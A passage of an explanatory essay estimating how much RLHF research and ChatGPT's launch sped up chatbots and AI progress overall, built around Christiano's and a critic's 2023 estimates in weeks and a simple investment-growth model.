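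If there had been no RLHF research at all, OpenAI would have lacked both the algorithm and the team that produced InstructGPT, with its labelers and its collection of demonstrations, because that team grew out of the effort to put RLHF into products. OpenAI might also have noticed later what its customers wanted, and Anthropic and DeepMind would have had to build their assistants by other means. A delay of some months seems almost certain.

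The upper end assumes that every large developer refuses to launch a chatbot without something like RLHF, and that one of them starts work on it only in early 2022, when a good base model is available. OpenAI took from 2018 to 2020 to get from its first serious project on language models to a method ready for products. At the same pace, the newcomer would finish during 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT, and would still have to build the chatbot. Better models and more money might have shortened that work. If one developer had been willing to launch with supervised training, reranking and a filter, the delay could have been close to the lower end.

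The delay could also exceed two years. If Amodei is right that OpenAI scaled up its language models partly to use RLHF on them, the base models might have come later too, which would push back every date above. The range assumes that the base models would have arrived about when they did.

### A delay to chatbots is not a delay to AI

If the public had got its first good chatbot in March 2023 instead of November 2022, AI research would still have advanced in the meantime. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and Google and Anthropic were already training large models. ChatGPT mainly made more people want to fund such work, and more urgently.

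Christiano and the critic tried to put numbers on this in early 2023. The critic first estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano found this unreasonable at first. He argued that ChatGPT had made such an impression because people had not realised how good language models already were, and that they would have found out anyway, probably by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought the estimate should consider how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

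The argument became calmer once the critic explained what counted as investment. The critic guessed that the world would spend between $200 billion and $500 billion on AI in 2023, including what large companies spent internally. The $10 billion is then a modest share:

$$\frac{10}{500} = 2\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{10}{200} = 5\%$$

The critic had also reached the $10 billion figure a second way. Total investment seemed to vary by about half from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on whether particular products took off. That would attribute between $50 billion and $125 billion of the variation to all AI products. ChatGPT's share would be 8% to 20% of this, which did not seem excessive for the most successful AI product of recent years. When the bank UBS later estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, the critic raised the estimate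 of its impact by half.

Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He guessed it might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks. He expected less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would probably have caused a total slowdown of one to four weeks, including effects other than money.

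A simple model shows why a few per cent comes to only a few weeks. Suppose AI investment grows by a fixed proportion every year and ChatGPT permanently raises it by a fraction *s*. The higher level of spending then arrives early by

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+s)}{\ln(1+g)}\ \text{years}$$

where *g* is the yearly growth rate. If investment doubles every year, *g* is 1, and an increase of 2 to 5% brings everything forward by about 1.5 to 3.7 weeks. If it grows by only 30% a year, the same increase is worth about 4 to 10 weeks. The model is crude, since it treats progress as depending on spending alone, but it shows how much the answer turns on an assumption about growth. Christiano listed the growth of investment among the details that mattered, along with diminishing returns and the supply of skilled people.

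The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, and thought such money might matter three to five times as much as ordinary investment in AI. This would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to between 3 and 10 weeks. The critic also raised the estimate because extra investment might attract more investment, and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

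The critic worried less about the weeks than about ChatGPT drawing more organisations into the field. Google and Microsoft seemed to the critic less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and their commitment would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter answered that large companies often welcome regulation because they can afford the costs better than smaller competitors can. The commenter also expected a series of startling products to make the public more willing to restrain AI.

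### Are the weeks plausible?

The investment figures were guesses, and one commenter thought they were far too high. If a big technology company spent $50 billion a year on AI, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, it would employ about 55,000 people on AI. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each in total. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. If so, $10 billion would be 20% of the total, and Christiano's conversion into weeks would no longer hold. But the critic had used the large totals to defend the $10 billion figure, so a smaller total would weaken the case for that figure too.

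If OpenAI had kept to its March plan, the public would have waited about 15 weeks longer for the chatbot. Christiano's one to four weeks then means that between 7% and 27% of that delay would have carried over to AI as a whole, while the critic's 8 to 16 weeks means between 53% and 107%. The critic's range is hard to accept if ChatGPT only moved the boom's starting date, because much research would have continued anyway. It makes more sense if the launch also made the race permanently faster, for example by alarming Google when nothing else would have. Christiano's figure seems closer to the truth for the launch alone, though his lower end leaves very little room for such effects.

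Neither estimate was specifically about RLHF, but the critic's was nearly equivalent to one because the critic gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT. Christiano gave RLHF less credit, and he later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He added that hastening a public awakening like ChatGPT's by a week was not a major harm and might be a benefit.

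Better estimates have been slow to appear. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said its attempts to forecast how much a launch speeds up the race between developers were still experimental. The 2026 Reuters story gives no figure for how much sooner the boom came. Amodei's "few months" is his estimate of the time Anthropic gained for the world by holding Claude back, and he did not say how he reached it.

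The sums in the 2023 exchange seem small compared with later spending. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that Google's yearly capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion. If that rise took four years at a steady pace, starting it three months earlier would have added about $9 billion to a typical year's spending at Google alone. The critic's $10 billion would then be low for the whole industry. The estimate in weeks would not increase, because this calculation moves the whole boom by three months at most, and AI progress by less.
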